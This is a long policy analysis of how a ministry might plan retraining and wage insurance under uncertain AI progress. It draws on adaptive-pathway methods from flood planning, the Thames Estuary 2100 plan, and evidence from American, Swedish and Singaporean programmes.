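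Winter and Bullock's strategy is "radical" because of how much they would spend. They argue that a measure with a 95% chance of being useless is still worth paying for if it has a 5% chance of improving the transition to transformative AI. This argument is too broad, since advocates of pandemic or nuclear safety could make the same claim on the same budget. It also gives a ministry no way to choose between two measures that might each help. The more modest version of the strategy, in which governments spend heavily on whatever takes longest to build, does not depend on this argument.

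Some critics will suspect that the plan is convenient for AI companies. It delays binding limits and charges taxpayers for the preparations, and several leading companies have called for more audits or government testing. Winter and Bullock do not list this among the objections they answer. They come closest when they argue against leaving AI to private governance, on the grounds that companies have to put their shareholders first and can ignore voluntary standards. They also think preparation would benefit companies, because an unprepared government might pass harsh and clumsy rules in a crisis. That is reasonable, but a company could comply with every reporting rule on their list and still release a dangerous system, so the plan protects the public only if a government eventually uses what it has built.

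Another objection is that the plan is too weak if AI moves fast. Its proponents accept that governments may need to do much more if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. But they argue that stricter measures, such as a treaty banning the most advanced development, have no realistic chance of passing soon, and that people who want them should support these steps in the meantime. Bullock (2026) adds that even if stricter measures are needed, the plan is better than the status quo. Neither reply covers the case in which the danger arrives before the preparations are finished, or so soon afterwards that legislators have no time to agree on what to do.

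People who distrust governments have the opposite worry, that new powers will tempt officials to use them. Winter and Bullock admit they cannot rule this out. They answer that their measures mostly gather information and build expertise, which would be hard to turn against citizens, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. They deliberately left out wider emergency powers. As a warning, they cite a dispute in which they think the US Department of War misused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation. They also suggest governments should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. These safeguards depend on legislators willing to enforce them, and a government bent on abuse might well have a compliant legislature.

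### What a training programme can and cannot undo

Option value depends on how hard a decision is to reverse, and a training programme contains many decisions that differ in this respect.

| Part of the programme | If the ministry changes its mind |
|---|---|
| Trainees' time | Nobody can give it back |
| Buildings | The ministry can sell or reuse them, often at a loss if it fitted them out for one subject |
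| Contracts with providers | The ministry pays until they end, or pays to leave early |
| Teachers and links with employers | They scatter when a course closes and take years to rebuild |
| Curriculum | Staff can rewrite it between one class and the next |
| Places per year | The ministry can raise or cut them at the next funding round |

The ministry can decide quickly on the items that are easy to change and take more care over the others. It can also pay more for a decision that is easier to undo. Suppose a provider offers 1,000 places a year for three years at £6,000 each, or charges more per place for a contract the ministry can end each year. In the fast scenario, ending the contract after the first year avoids a loss of £2,000 on each of 2,000 places, or £4 million. In the other scenarios, the ministry pays the extra on all 3,000 places and gets nothing for it. If the scenarios are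 equally likely and the ministry recognises fast progress within the year, the flexible contract is worth up to about £570 more per place.

Tewari makes a similar point about firms. Committing early is safer if the system can take in later improvements without more spending, and he calculates how much of the improvement it must capture for immediate deployment to be the best choice. In his example, a system that captures 20% of later progress loses money, and a pilot is the best choice, while one that captures 80% is worth deploying immediately. For a ministry, the equivalent is a training centre that can switch subjects. Committing fully to one is much less risky than committing fully to 1,000 coding places.

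When the ministry keeps its options open, everyone it deals with faces more uncertainty. Pindyck's work on investment suggests that when firms cannot recover their spending, a stable and credible policy may encourage investment more than tax incentives do. A college that might lose its contract every spring will hesitate to hire good teachers or spend years getting to know employers. The £570 would have to cover that loss of quality as well as the provider's risk. As a compromise, a ministry could guarantee a provider a minimum number of places for several years while leaving the subject open.

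Closing a programme can be as hard to reverse as starting one. If the ministry stops all coding courses to wait for better information, and AI progress turns out to be slow, the teachers may have left and the employers may have stopped calling. The 10% cost of a year's delay in the table of payoffs assumes that the course can restart at full strength. A small pilot keeps the staff together, which may be the best reason to prefer it to waiting, since the two are otherwise worth almost the same.

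The trainees have the least protection. The ministry's £6,000 covers teaching but not the wages they give up to attend. Someone who leaves a job paying £450 a week for a 16-week course loses £7,200. In the fast scenario, the course raises their later earnings by £4,000, so they end up £3,200 worse off, on top of the state's loss. The ministry can stop after 100 places and count the pilot as money well spent, but the 100 trainees cannot get those months back. It could pay them an allowance while they train, or promise wage insurance if the jobs do not appear. Either would add to the cost of the pilot, and the ministry should include it when comparing a pilot with waiting.

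## Plans that change when set signs appear

A ministry that keeps its options open also has to know when to use them. If it waits until everyone agrees that coding courses have stopped working, it will train several more classes for jobs that no longer exist. In an adaptive plan, officials decide in advance which signs to watch and what they will do when one reaches a set level. Flood engineers have taken this idea furthest, because a barrier takes decades to plan and build and nobody knows how fast the sea will rise.

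### Finding the point where each action stops working

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes the method step by step. Planners first set a measurable standard for success, such as a limit on how often a region runs short of water. They then list the possible actions and work out the conditions under which each would no longer meet that standard. Haasnoot and colleagues call these conditions the action's *adaptation tipping point*, and the date when they arrive its *sell-by date*. If a sea wall fails once the sea has risen by half a metre, that rise is its tipping point, and its sell-by date depends on how fast the sea rises in each scenario. The date only has to be roughly right, for example "in 40 to 60 years".

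The planners then draw the routes between actions as a kind of metro map. Each action is a line that ends at its tipping point, with stations where planners can change to another line. In an invented example from the paper, current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and planners can choose among four actions. Actions A and D would meet the targets for the full hundred years in every scenario, and Action C would do so in every scenario but one. Action B would meet them for only about five years, so planners who chose it would soon have to pay for another action. A scorecard beside the map compares the costs and side effects of each route.

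The map also shows planners which choices rule out others. Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake that stores fresh water. They estimated that current policy would be good enough for about 30 years and that modest improvements would add about ten. After that, engineers could prevent floods by letting the lake rise with the sea and building up the dikes, or by keeping the lake at its present level with much larger pumps. If they chose the pumps, they could no longer raise the lake to store more water for droughts. The estimates came from expert judgement and early model results, so they illustrate the method and are not a plan for the lake.

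Finally, planners choose *signposts*, the indicators they will watch, and *triggers*, the levels at which they will act. A trigger has to be reached early enough to leave time to prepare the next action. Officials might then correct the plan, defend it against a passing problem, or start again if its basic assumptions have failed. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, also allow for opportunity tipping points, such as a fall in costs that makes a new action worthwhile.

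The fictitious ministry can apply the same steps to its coding course. In the earlier example, 40% of trainees find programming jobs. If that share fell to 24% in the steady scenario, the course would just break even, so 24% is its tipping point.

| Action | Stops working when | Possible next actions | What to prepare now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding course | Fewer than 24% of trainees find programming jobs | Another subject, or wage insurance | Contracts that leave the subject open |
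| Course in another subject | Too few trainees find work in that field | A third subject, or wage insurance | Links with employers in several fields |
| Wage insurance | Displaced workers cannot find even lower-paid jobs | Longer unemployment benefits | Legal power to extend benefits |

The trigger has to be well above 24% because the ministry's response is delayed. Suppose it learns a class's results a year after the class starts, because the course takes four months, graduates have six months to find work and providers take two months to report. If it then needs another year to run down its contracts, the total delay is two years. With the job rate falling by four percentage points a year, the ministry must act at 32%. With the rate falling by eight points a year, it must act at 40%, the current rate. Graduates' results are therefore a good signpost for slow change but come too late for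 fast change.

### London's flood plan

The Thames Barrier is a row of movable gates that closes across the river when a storm tide threatens London. Thames Estuary 2100, the plan for the barrier and the walls on either side of it, is one of the best-known adaptive plans in use. *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), a fact sheet on the plan, gives its thresholds.

| Signpost | Threshold | What must be ready by then |
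|---|---|---|
| Closures of the barrier per year, on average | 50 | Upstream defences 0.5 m higher, with another 0.5 m in a later phase |
| Extreme water level at Southend, near the sea | 5.24 m | Downstream defences 0.3 m or 0.6 m higher, and new ones at Gravesend |
| Extreme water level at the barrier | 6.5 m | An improved or new barrier, and downstream defences another 1 m to 1.5 m higher |

An extreme level here is one that the water has a 0.1% chance of reaching in any year. Closures are limited because the gates need maintenance. According to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, closing them too often would make them less reliable, harm water quality upstream and obstruct ships. With higher walls upstream, the operators could let bigger tides through and close the gates less often.

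The government does not yet have to choose what to do when the water at the barrier approaches 6.5 m. It can improve the existing barrier, combine it with flood storage at four sites, build a new one downstream, or build one with locks and a second set of gates that could close as often as necessary.

The closure threshold is an average because single years vary so much. The barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, mostly to help the river cope with heavy rain, and a rule that reacted to one bad winter would have started decades of building work too early. Brand and Haigh describe a tool that planners use to separate the trend from the weather. It simulates many combinations of sea level, tides, storm surges and river flow, and gives the minimum, average and maximum number of closures for each future period.

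The count also depends on the operator's decisions. The Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary* describes a plan to stop closing the barrier for smaller river floods, to save closures for floods from the sea. This is a sensible way to make the barrier last longer, but anyone comparing counts from before and after the change has to allow for it.

The Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The first full update, described in the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, moved the deadline for raising the upstream defences from 2065 to 2050. It also moved the decision on the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040, with the chosen option working by 2070. Planners had favoured two of the options, but they kept all the options open because the costs and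 benefits now looked so similar. They also found that raising the downstream defences would take 10 to 15 years of planning instead of five.

Estimates of the barrier's sell-by date have moved in both directions. PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* reports that the agency expected it to last until 2070, four decades longer than first thought, because of better maintenance and new sea-level projections. In August 2026 the agency posted a summary of its 15-year monitoring review, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). Later that month a Russian news agency summarised a Financial Times report that Britain would need a new barrier 20 years earlier than planned because of climate change (РИА Новости's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026)). If that means 2050, the timetable no longer works. It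 allows 30 years between choosing an option and having it in operation, so ministers would have had to choose in 2020. Even a careful adaptive plan can run out of time if the estimated sell-by date moves earlier by more than the plan's margin.

A ministry copying this plan would have to review its indicators much more often than every five years. At the pace METR measured in January 2026, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would double about 14 times in that period. Training providers and employers will also react to the plan, unlike the sea.

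### Matching the evidence to the policy

Sarma and colleagues sort AI policies into three groups according to what evidence, if any, should change them. Safety and security measures should respond to what AI systems have been shown to be able to do, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it. Support for research, computing and skilled specialists should continue at a steady rate whatever people believe about AI timelines, because these investments take years to mature and are wasteful to stop and restart. Labour measures, including retraining, can respond to observable effects such as job losses, falling wages and rising productivity.

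The reason to tie labour measures to set signs is that AI capability is a poor guide to what happens to jobs. A Danish government that had acted on exposure scores alone in 2023 would have prepared for large effects that had not appeared by the end of 2024. But Sarma and colleagues stress that such plans work only if the money and retraining places are ready beforehand. They also accept that if AI took over a large share of office work quickly, retraining might fail altogether, because comparable new jobs might not appear in time.

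Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic "trip wires". AI systems have passed professional examinations and reached top scores on benchmarks whose designers expected them to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically at any of these points. They think this is partly because thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and partly because people disagreed at the time about what each milestone meant. They would use indicators to organise regular assessment without committing to a particular response.

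That record is weaker evidence against trip wires than it looks, because no law had committed governments to respond to those milestones. Sarma and colleagues do recommend triggers for *reassessment*. One trigger is AI's ability to complete a software project lasting several weeks on its own. If the best models can now handle tasks of about two working days and METR's trend continues, they would reach tasks of three working weeks in about a year. The ministry would then review its coding courses before most people on a newly approved programme had started looking for work.

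Coding courses do not fit neatly into the labour group because their value depends on the job market a year or two after the ministry approves them, so evidence of past job losses arrives late. A reasonable compromise is to take cheap steps, such as signing shorter contracts, in response to evidence about AI's capability, and to wait for labour-market evidence before closing courses.

### How much is lost while help is on its way

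Suppose a government promises to expand retraining and wage insurance once AI has displaced 2% of the workers in exposed occupations. If the statistics take 6 months to show this, legislation takes another 12, and adding training places takes 12 more, help arrives 30 months after displacement passed 2%.

If displacement grows at a constant rate, then:

displacement when help arrives = trigger level × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

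If displacement doubles every year, it grows from 2% to 11.3% in 30 months. If the government had passed the necessary powers and signed standby contracts with providers in advance, it would still wait 6 months for the data, but would need only 3 more to open places.

| Displacement when help arrives | Doubles every year | Doubles every five years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing ready (30 months) | 11.3% | 2.8% |
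| Powers and providers ready (9 months) | 3.4% | 2.2% |

In a country with a million workers in exposed occupations, readiness means that about 80,000 fewer people lose their jobs before help starts in the fast case, and about 6,000 fewer in the slow one. Whether standby contracts are worth their price therefore depends mainly on how seriously the government takes the fast case. (Nothing doubles forever, so the formula is useful only for the early years.)

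The government could instead prepare nothing in advance and set a lower trigger. If displacement doubles every year and help takes 30 months to arrive, the government would have to act at 0.6% displacement for help to start at 3.4%. A figure that small is hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in employment, so the government would risk acting on a false alarm. Once powers and providers are ready, most of the remaining delay comes from the statistics. If payroll records cut the data lag from six months to one, help would arrive at 2.5% displacement instead of 3.4%.

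These figures only cover the period until places open. If displacement doubled every year, a 16-week course that began as soon as places opened would produce its first graduates when displacement had reached 4.2% in the prepared country and 14% in the unprepared one.

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. In the model, displaced workers wait for retraining, and some leave the labour force permanently when the queue grows or pay falls in the jobs they are training for. AI eventually automates the same share of work however fast firms adopt it, but faster adoption displaces workers over fewer years. At its peak, the yearly flow of displaced workers equals that share times the speed of adoption, divided by four. If the share is 20%, a speed of 0.4 gives a peak of 2% of workers a year, and a speed of 0.8 gives 4%. A training system that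 could absorb 3% a year would be able to handle the lower peak but not the higher one, and some of the workers it could not absorb would never return to work.

Levy Yeyati concludes that better retraining capacity makes faster adoption safer, so governments should not treat retraining and adoption as alternatives. But the model assumes that retraining leads to jobs at a steady rate, and England's bootcamps give some reason to doubt this. Extra training places would do little for people who finish a course and find no vacancies.

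### Choosing signposts for coding courses

A good signpost changes early, does not fluctuate for unrelated reasons, and is hard for people with a stake in the outcome to distort. None of the obvious candidates for coding reskilling meets all three criteria.

| Signpost | Speed | Noise | Risk of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior programming vacancies | Weeks | High | Low |
| Graduates who find programming jobs | About a year | Moderate | High if providers report their own results |
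| Employers' use of AI | A few months | Moderate | Moderate |
| Length of software task AI can complete | Weeks after a model's release | High for long tasks | Moderate |

Vacancies are quick to count because employers advertise online. But they can fall for reasons other than AI, such as rising interest rates, and some employers advertise posts they do not intend to fill. Averaging over several months reduces random variation. Suppose this variation moves the monthly count by about 10% either way (one standard deviation) and the ministry acts on a 20% fall. Using single months, it would get a false alarm about once every four years. Using a three-month average, it would almost never get one, and it would notice a steady decline only about a month later than with single months. Averaging cannot distinguish the effects of AI from those of a recession, which lasts for many months. To do that,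 the ministry could compare junior programming vacancies with junior vacancies in less exposed work, much as the American payroll study compared jobs within the same firm.

The share of graduates who find programming jobs is closest to what the ministry cares about, but it is slow to measure and easy to distort once money depends on it. Suppose a provider's true rate is 22%, below the tipping point of 24%. If it replaces a tenth of its trainees with people who already know how to program, 80% of whom find jobs, its rate rises to about 28% without better teaching. Checking results against tax records would stop providers from exaggerating them, but to prevent this kind of selection the ministry would also have to adjust for trainees' earlier experience or choose trainees by lottery.

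Figures on employers' use of AI depend on how the survey question is worded. A firm that lets staff use a chatbot and a firm that has rebuilt its software team around AI agents may both say they use AI. A survey would be more useful if it included a question on whether firms had changed the number of beginners they hire. Some firms may also overstate their use of AI to impress investors.

The length of the tasks AI can complete gives the earliest warning but has the weakest link to jobs. METR's estimates for long tasks are so imprecise that nobody could have said whether Claude Opus 4.6 had met a trigger set at 40 hours. Sarma and colleagues warn that leading benchmarks often become useless within two years, as models reach the top score or learn the answers from their training data. They recommend tests that change often, secret questions and several imperfect indicators instead of one.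 They also think yearly assessments would be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s.

The ministry could tie each signpost to a proportionate step. When AI can reliably complete a working week of programming, it might stop signing contracts that last more than a year. When junior programming vacancies have fallen 20% relative to other junior vacancies, it might move a quarter of its coding places to other subjects. When the share of graduates finding programming jobs falls to 32%, it might review whether to fund any coding places at all. A false alarm at the first step would do little harm, and by the last step the ministry would have evidence from its own trainees.

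### Writing the change into law

A trigger matters only if someone has the legal power to act on it. A *sunset clause* ends a law or programme on a set date unless legislators renew it. The American terrorism insurance law worked this way, and its renewal in 2007 forced Congress to look at the evidence. But a sunset can also end a programme that works, or leave a gap, as when VET TEC ended before its successor was due to start. The expiry date is not tied to the pace of AI progress, so it may come too early or too late.

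*Delegated powers* let a minister or agency change the details without a new law. They suit fast change, because officials can revise a list of subjects in weeks, but a later government can reverse the changes just as easily. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give the example of the American executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. They compared four major AI frameworks, from the United States, China and the European Union, and found that all could be changed but none specified what information should lead to a change. They do not think this is necessarily a fault, since very detailed rules cannot anticipate everything. A retraining law could take a middle course by naming the signposts in the statute and leaving the trigger levels to regulations.

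An *automatic formula* changes payments without any decision. The American extended unemployment benefits programme, created in 1970, pays people for longer when a state's unemployment is high and well above its level in the previous two years. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that it was no longer above that earlier level. Many states were about to lose the extra weeks while large numbers of people were still out of work, so in December 2010 Congress let states look back three years instead of two. Formulas are fast and hard to ignore, but they can fail in conditions their designers did not foresee. They suit wage insurance, where the response is a payment, better than courses, where someone must judge what to teach.

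*Scheduled reviews*, like those in the Thames plan, leave room for judgement. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends adaptive regulation as the normal approach to new technologies, with periodic reviews and studies of how earlier rules turned out. It also warns that people may react to a rule by evading it or campaigning against it. A review can produce a document that nobody acts on, and a fixed cycle may be too slow. The ministry could hold a review every year, or sooner if a trigger is met.

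The European Union's AI Act shows what can happen when legislators write dates into a law. The Act came into force in August 2024 and set strict duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside products such as machinery from 2 August 2027. Companies expected to meet them mainly by following technical standards, which the European standards bodies did not finish in time. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amendment came into force on 27 July, six days before the first original deadline.

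Companies that spent money to comply by August 2026 gained nothing over those that bet on a delay, and both will remember this when the next deadline approaches. The European Commission first proposed that the duties start once the standards and other support were ready, with the two later dates as a final limit. The final law kept only the dates. The condition would have tied the start to actual readiness, but it would also have given some of the companies that help write the standards a reason to work slowly. A final date limits that incentive, though legislators can move that date too.

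The Thames dates have also moved, but companies and residents could see why. The agency published the thresholds, and it changes the dates when its projections of water level or planning time change. A retraining law could likewise state the threshold and publish the expected date as a forecast that officials update on a known schedule.

### When governments ignore their own triggers

Even a well-designed trigger can fail because people have reasons not to act on it. Mengesha explains that organisations resist written triggers in AI safety because the triggers expose awkward trade-offs and take away discretion that managers may want later. False alarms damage the system's credibility and bring pressure to relax it, and missed alarms let harm build up unseen. Without steady funding, monitoring declines into occasional check-ins that warn nobody. Mengesha is writing about AI companies and their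 regulators, but a minister who has just opened a coding centre would have much the same reasons to resist a trigger.

The people who benefit from an old programme defend it. Training companies, colleges and mayors know they would each lose a contract or a centre if the ministry closed coding places, while the trainees who would do better on another course do not yet know who they are. Providers in England have already got a programme's terms changed, as the department paid them earlier after they complained. Providers would probably argue that any fall in vacancies was temporary, and nobody could prove them wrong while economists still dispute the cause of the recent fall.

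One remedy is a law requiring the minister, within say 60 days of a trigger, either to take the prepared step or to publish the reasons for not taking it. A statistics office, not the training department, should calculate the signposts, and ministers should not be able to cut its funding when the figures are embarrassing.

Mengesha also suggests that organisations could put down a deposit and lose it if they fail to act when their own declared triggers are met. A ministry could adapt this by asking each provider to state in its bid what it would do if its graduates' job rate fell to 32%, and by holding back part of the fee until the provider had done it. Providers with little capital might not bid on those terms, so the amount held back would have to be small.

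Providers also need some stability, which the ministry can offer by limiting how quickly it changes the number of funded places. Suppose it funds 1,000 coding places a year and promises to cut no more than 250 of them in any year. If AI progress is fast, the ministry will still fund 750, 500 and then 250 places in the three years after the trigger, and lose about £2,000 on each, or £3 million in all. Contracts that don't specify the subject would reduce this loss, but programming teachers would still have to retrain or leave, and the ministry should expect them to object.

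## How the main interventions perform in slow and fast scenarios

A trigger for changing course helps a ministry only if the ministry has a better use for the money. It could modernise its coding courses, pay for other kinds of training, offer wage insurance, support junior jobs or give people an income. Each choice rests on a different assumption about the labour market. Researchers gathered most of the evidence on these options before AI could do much office work, so any view of how they would perform in the fast scenario involves a good deal of judgement.

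### Coding courses rebuilt around AI tools

Singapore is betting that employers will keep needing programmers who can direct AI. In May 2026 it announced a plan to train 40,000 technology professionals, including final-year students, over three years (Singapore Economic Development Board, 2026). The aim is for software engineers to move to higher-value tasks and coordinate complex systems using AI agents (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *National AI Impact Programme*, 2026).

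One course under the plan, AIxTech, has ten online modules that take 18 hours in total. According to AI Singapore, the national programme that runs it, learners practise briefing an AI coding assistant, choosing what information to give it, testing its output and coordinating several agents. They also study new risks, such as attackers registering the names of software packages that AI tools tend to invent. Learners can try several companies' tools for three months, and those who finish the course get S$600 in credits to continue. Citizens and permanent residents who work in technology pay S$196.20 instead of the full price of S$2,186.93.

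AIxTech is too new to have results, but it risks little money. In the fictitious ministry's fast scenario, the discount rate and the yearly decline in the gain add up to 50%, so a course pays for itself if the first year's gain is at least half its cost. The full fee before tax is about S$2,006, and the total cost is about S$2,600 if the fee does not cover the credits. At that higher cost, the course would pay for itself with a first-year gain of S$1,300, even if the skill lost almost half its value every year.

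The course is also somewhat less likely to go out of date because it teaches several competing tools. TechNode Global reports that a group of agencies, industry bodies and a union affiliate will update the training as jobs change.

But AIxTech is for people who already work in technology or are about to graduate in it. A ministry that rebuilt a 16-week course for former clerks would be making a riskier assumption, that people can learn to direct AI without first spending years writing code. The American payroll study gives reason for doubt, since employment fell among young developers but not older ones. However, Erik Brynjolfsson and other economists found that AI assistants helped less experienced customer service staff catch up with their colleagues. Checking code may be harder for a beginner, because a program can appear to work and still contain a serious fault.

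Better course content adds a lot of value if AI progress is steady but little if it is fast. Suppose rebuilding the course cuts the yearly loss of the gain by five percentage points. In the steady scenario, the loss falls from 16% to 11%, and the course's net value rises from £4,000 to about £7,300 a person. In the fast scenario, the loss falls from 46% to 41%, and net value rises from −£2,000 to about −£1,600.

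### General retraining

The largest study of retraining for people in AI-exposed jobs is *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025). It uses records from the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), the main American law on public job training, to compare jobseekers who got free training with those who got only help finding work. Of about 1.67 million periods of training between 2012 and 2023, it includes the roughly 108,000 that had complete records and a suitable match.

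The economists paired each trainee with one person who had received only job-search help. Both had left the programme in the same year and came from the same broad group of occupations with a similar level of AI exposure. Among the people who met those conditions, the economists chose the one most similar in age, sex, education, benefit receipt and location. They then compared the pair's earnings in the three quarters before the programme and the three quarters after it.

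After training, people from exposed occupations earned about $1,470 (14%) more a quarter than matched comparison workers. Trainees from less exposed occupations gained more. People who trained for "AI-intensive" work gained only about $1,040 a quarter, 29% less than the average for trainees from exposed occupations.

For the 29% figure, an occupation is AI-intensive if it scored above average on a 2017 rating of how well machines could do its tasks. The most exposed group includes cashiers, office clerks and customer service staff. The result is therefore a warning about training people for work that machines could do. It provides little evidence about teaching them to use AI, and it does not measure the return to programming courses specifically.

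The economists warn that the gains came mostly from the latest years, when employers were short of workers and may have been readier to hire someone with a new certificate. Hyman and colleagues later revised the paper with data to 2024, and now estimate that exposed workers gained about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 in 2022–24. They attribute the rise mainly to workers moving into less exposed occupations. If fast AI progress left employers with plenty of applicants, the pre-2020 figure would probably be the better guide, and even that might be too high.

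The matching also cannot account for differences that the records do not show, such as motivation, and caseworkers decided who got training. The pairs' similar earnings before the programme are reassuring. But the study omits the earnings trainees lost while on a course, and trainees stayed in the programme one or two quarters longer than their matches.

Other research is less encouraging. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, cite randomised trials of American public training that found no significant improvement in jobs or pay. They scored 23 million periods of participation in WIOA programmes between 2017 and 2023 on changes in pay and in how routine the work was. The median score was 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means no change. After the programme, 45% of people returned to their previous industry and 27% to their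 previous occupation.

These results conflict with the matching study less than they seem to. Only about 5% of the people in Jacobs and Canedy's records received any training, so the averages mostly reflect help with job search. The study also had no comparison group. Its measure of routine work suits the automation of the 2010s, and as Jacobs and Canedy acknowledge, someone who moves to less routine work may become more exposed to AI. Apprenticeships had the best results, though the people who get them are a select group. The apprenticeship results fit the WorkAdvance trial, in which training designed around particular employers raised pay.

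Three quarters is too short to show whether a gain lasts. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) examined the longer-term effects of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), an American programme that from 1962 to 2022 gave training and longer unemployment benefits to people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Government investigators decided each group's application, and some approved more than others. Hyman used the luck of which investigator a group got to compare workers from otherwise similar groups. Approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that time.

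A gain that shrinks by 20% a year loses 89% of its value over ten years, which is roughly what Hyman found. The ministry's slow scenario assumes a loss of only 6% a year, which would leave more than half the gain. If retraining gains usually fade by 20% a year, the coding course is worth about £2,300 a person, not £14,000, even without any effect from AI. Displaced factory workers differ from trainee programmers, and their gain may have faded because workers without training gradually found better jobs. But a coding graduate's advantage over similar people who missed a place would shrink for the same reason.

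The programme was still good value. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, report that TAA training gave workers benefits worth $2.70 for each dollar of net public spending, more than most adult training does. A large enough temporary gain can justify a course, so a ministry does not have to find an occupation that will be safe for thirty years.

### Training that workers choose

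In 2022 Sweden introduced paid study leave for people who want to retrain before they lose their jobs. They receive 80% of their pay, up to a limit, under an agreement between employers, unions and the government. Applicants must show that the training will strengthen their position in the labour market, but they are not restricted to an official list of courses. The Financial Times' *Pity the policymakers in the AI jobs tsunami*, a column from the summer of 2025, reports 136,000 applications, about 80% of them from people with jobs. These figures are evidence of demand, but they do not show how many people completed a course or what they earned afterwards.

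According to the column, workers can see danger and opportunity in their own trades better than ministers can. This is plausible for a bookkeeper who watches software take over invoices, but a worker who knows that one occupation is shrinking may not know which one will grow. Around 2015, many workers made the same bet on coding as governments did and paid for bootcamps themselves.

A stronger reason to let workers choose is that they will choose different occupations. If 1,000 trainees are spread evenly over 20 occupations, a mistake about programming affects 50 of them. The benefit is smaller if AI affects many office occupations at once.

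Trainees also need good information to choose well. The American system gives many of them vouchers to spend on a course, and Jacobs and Canedy describe participants confused by more than 75,000 programmes without comparable data on results. A ministry that copied Sweden would need to publish graduates' earnings for each course, preferably from tax records.

The leave is expensive. The trainee in the earlier example gave up £7,200 in pay to take a coding course. At 80% wage replacement, the state would cover £5,760 of that and also pay £6,000 for the course.

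| Net value of a coding course for someone with a job | Slow | Steady | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the trainee, without paid leave | £12,800 | £2,800 | −£3,200 |
| To the trainee, with paid leave | £18,560 | £8,560 | £2,560 |
| To the state, with paid leave | −£11,760 | −£11,760 | −£11,760 |
| To both together | £6,800 | −£3,200 | −£9,200 |

Paid leave protects the trainee in every scenario, but it moves the cost of the lost work to taxpayers without reducing it. When that cost is included, the course is worthwhile for an employed person only if the gain shrinks by less than about 11% a year. The table leaves out taxes, which would return some of the gain to the state. The course is easier to justify for people who are likely to lose their jobs soon anyway, because they give up less by leaving. A scheme in which four in five applicants have jobs may be paying many people to leave productive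 work, though some of them will have expected a layoff.

### Wage insurance

From 2009, displaced workers aged 50 or over in the TAA programme could choose wage insurance instead of training. It paid up to half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. Someone who had earned $50,000 and took a job at $40,000 would get $5,000 a year.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive used the age limit to measure the effect of wage insurance. Workers who lose their jobs at 49 are much like those who lose them at 51, so a sudden jump in outcomes at 50 probably comes from a rule that changes at that age. Disability insurance rules also change at 50, so the economists also looked at workers whose groups had applied to TAA and been turned down. Those workers faced the other changes at 50 but could not get wage insurance. Subtracting their jump from that of the approved workers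 leaves the effect of wage insurance. The data cover 76,500 workers who lost their jobs at about 1,000 firms.

Workers eligible for the insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. This effect disappeared after four years, but by then they had earned over $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments. Similar workers who were just too young to qualify earned $68,630 over the same four years, so the gain was about 26%. Most of the gain came from returning to work sooner. The insurance did not lead people to change industry or move to another area, and there was no sign that they accepted worse jobs.

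The scheme also saved public money. Hyman, Kovak and Leive estimate that extra tax revenue and lower unemployment benefits were worth $10,818 per eligible worker. Payments probably cost about $2,970 and administration $149, for a net saving of about $7,700. Payments were low partly because only about half of those eligible knew the scheme existed.

Earlier schemes abroad did less well. A Canadian trial in five cities paid 75% of the gap, but only to people who found a full-time job within 26 weeks, and its effect was modest. In Germany, workers had to apply before starting the new job, and few did. The American scheme had neither rule, and more than 30% of eligible workers who found a job took longer than 26 weeks to find it. A ministry should probably avoid early deadlines, tell people about the scheme when they lose their jobs, and start payments automatically.

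It would also need a higher income limit to help programmers. The American scheme covered only people whose new job paid $50,000 or less, so a developer whose pay fell from $120,000 to $70,000 would have received nothing.

Wage insurance makes lower-paid jobs more attractive and gives people a reason to search harder, but neither does much good if nobody is hiring. The American evidence partly eases this worry, because the sample covers the 2008 recession and its aftermath, and the effect of the insurance was no different in areas of high and low unemployment. However, fewer than 0.3% of new unemployment claimants were eligible, and in a scheme that small, an insured worker can get a job ahead of somebody else. If every jobseeker has insurance and there are too few jobs, harder searching mostly changes who gets them.

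A large scheme could also push wages down. If the insurance covers half the gap between old and new pay, a worker who accepts £1,000 less loses only £500, so employers who know this can offer less. The same economists raise this possibility in *Wage Insurance* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024) and note that it would reduce the benefits they found.

In the ministry's payoff table, wage insurance is worth £5,000 a person in the fast scenario. Suppose that figure assumes eight in ten displaced workers find another job. If only four in ten do and the value falls in proportion, it drops to £2,500. Wage insurance would still beat the coding course in that scenario, but once its value there falls below £4,500, the regret rule switches from the half-and-half mix to the coding course. The course is no better than before, yet a change in the value of a third option has again changed the rule's choice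 between the other two. A minister who followed the rule would then be giving trainees a course that loses money in the fast scenario, the one people were worried about.

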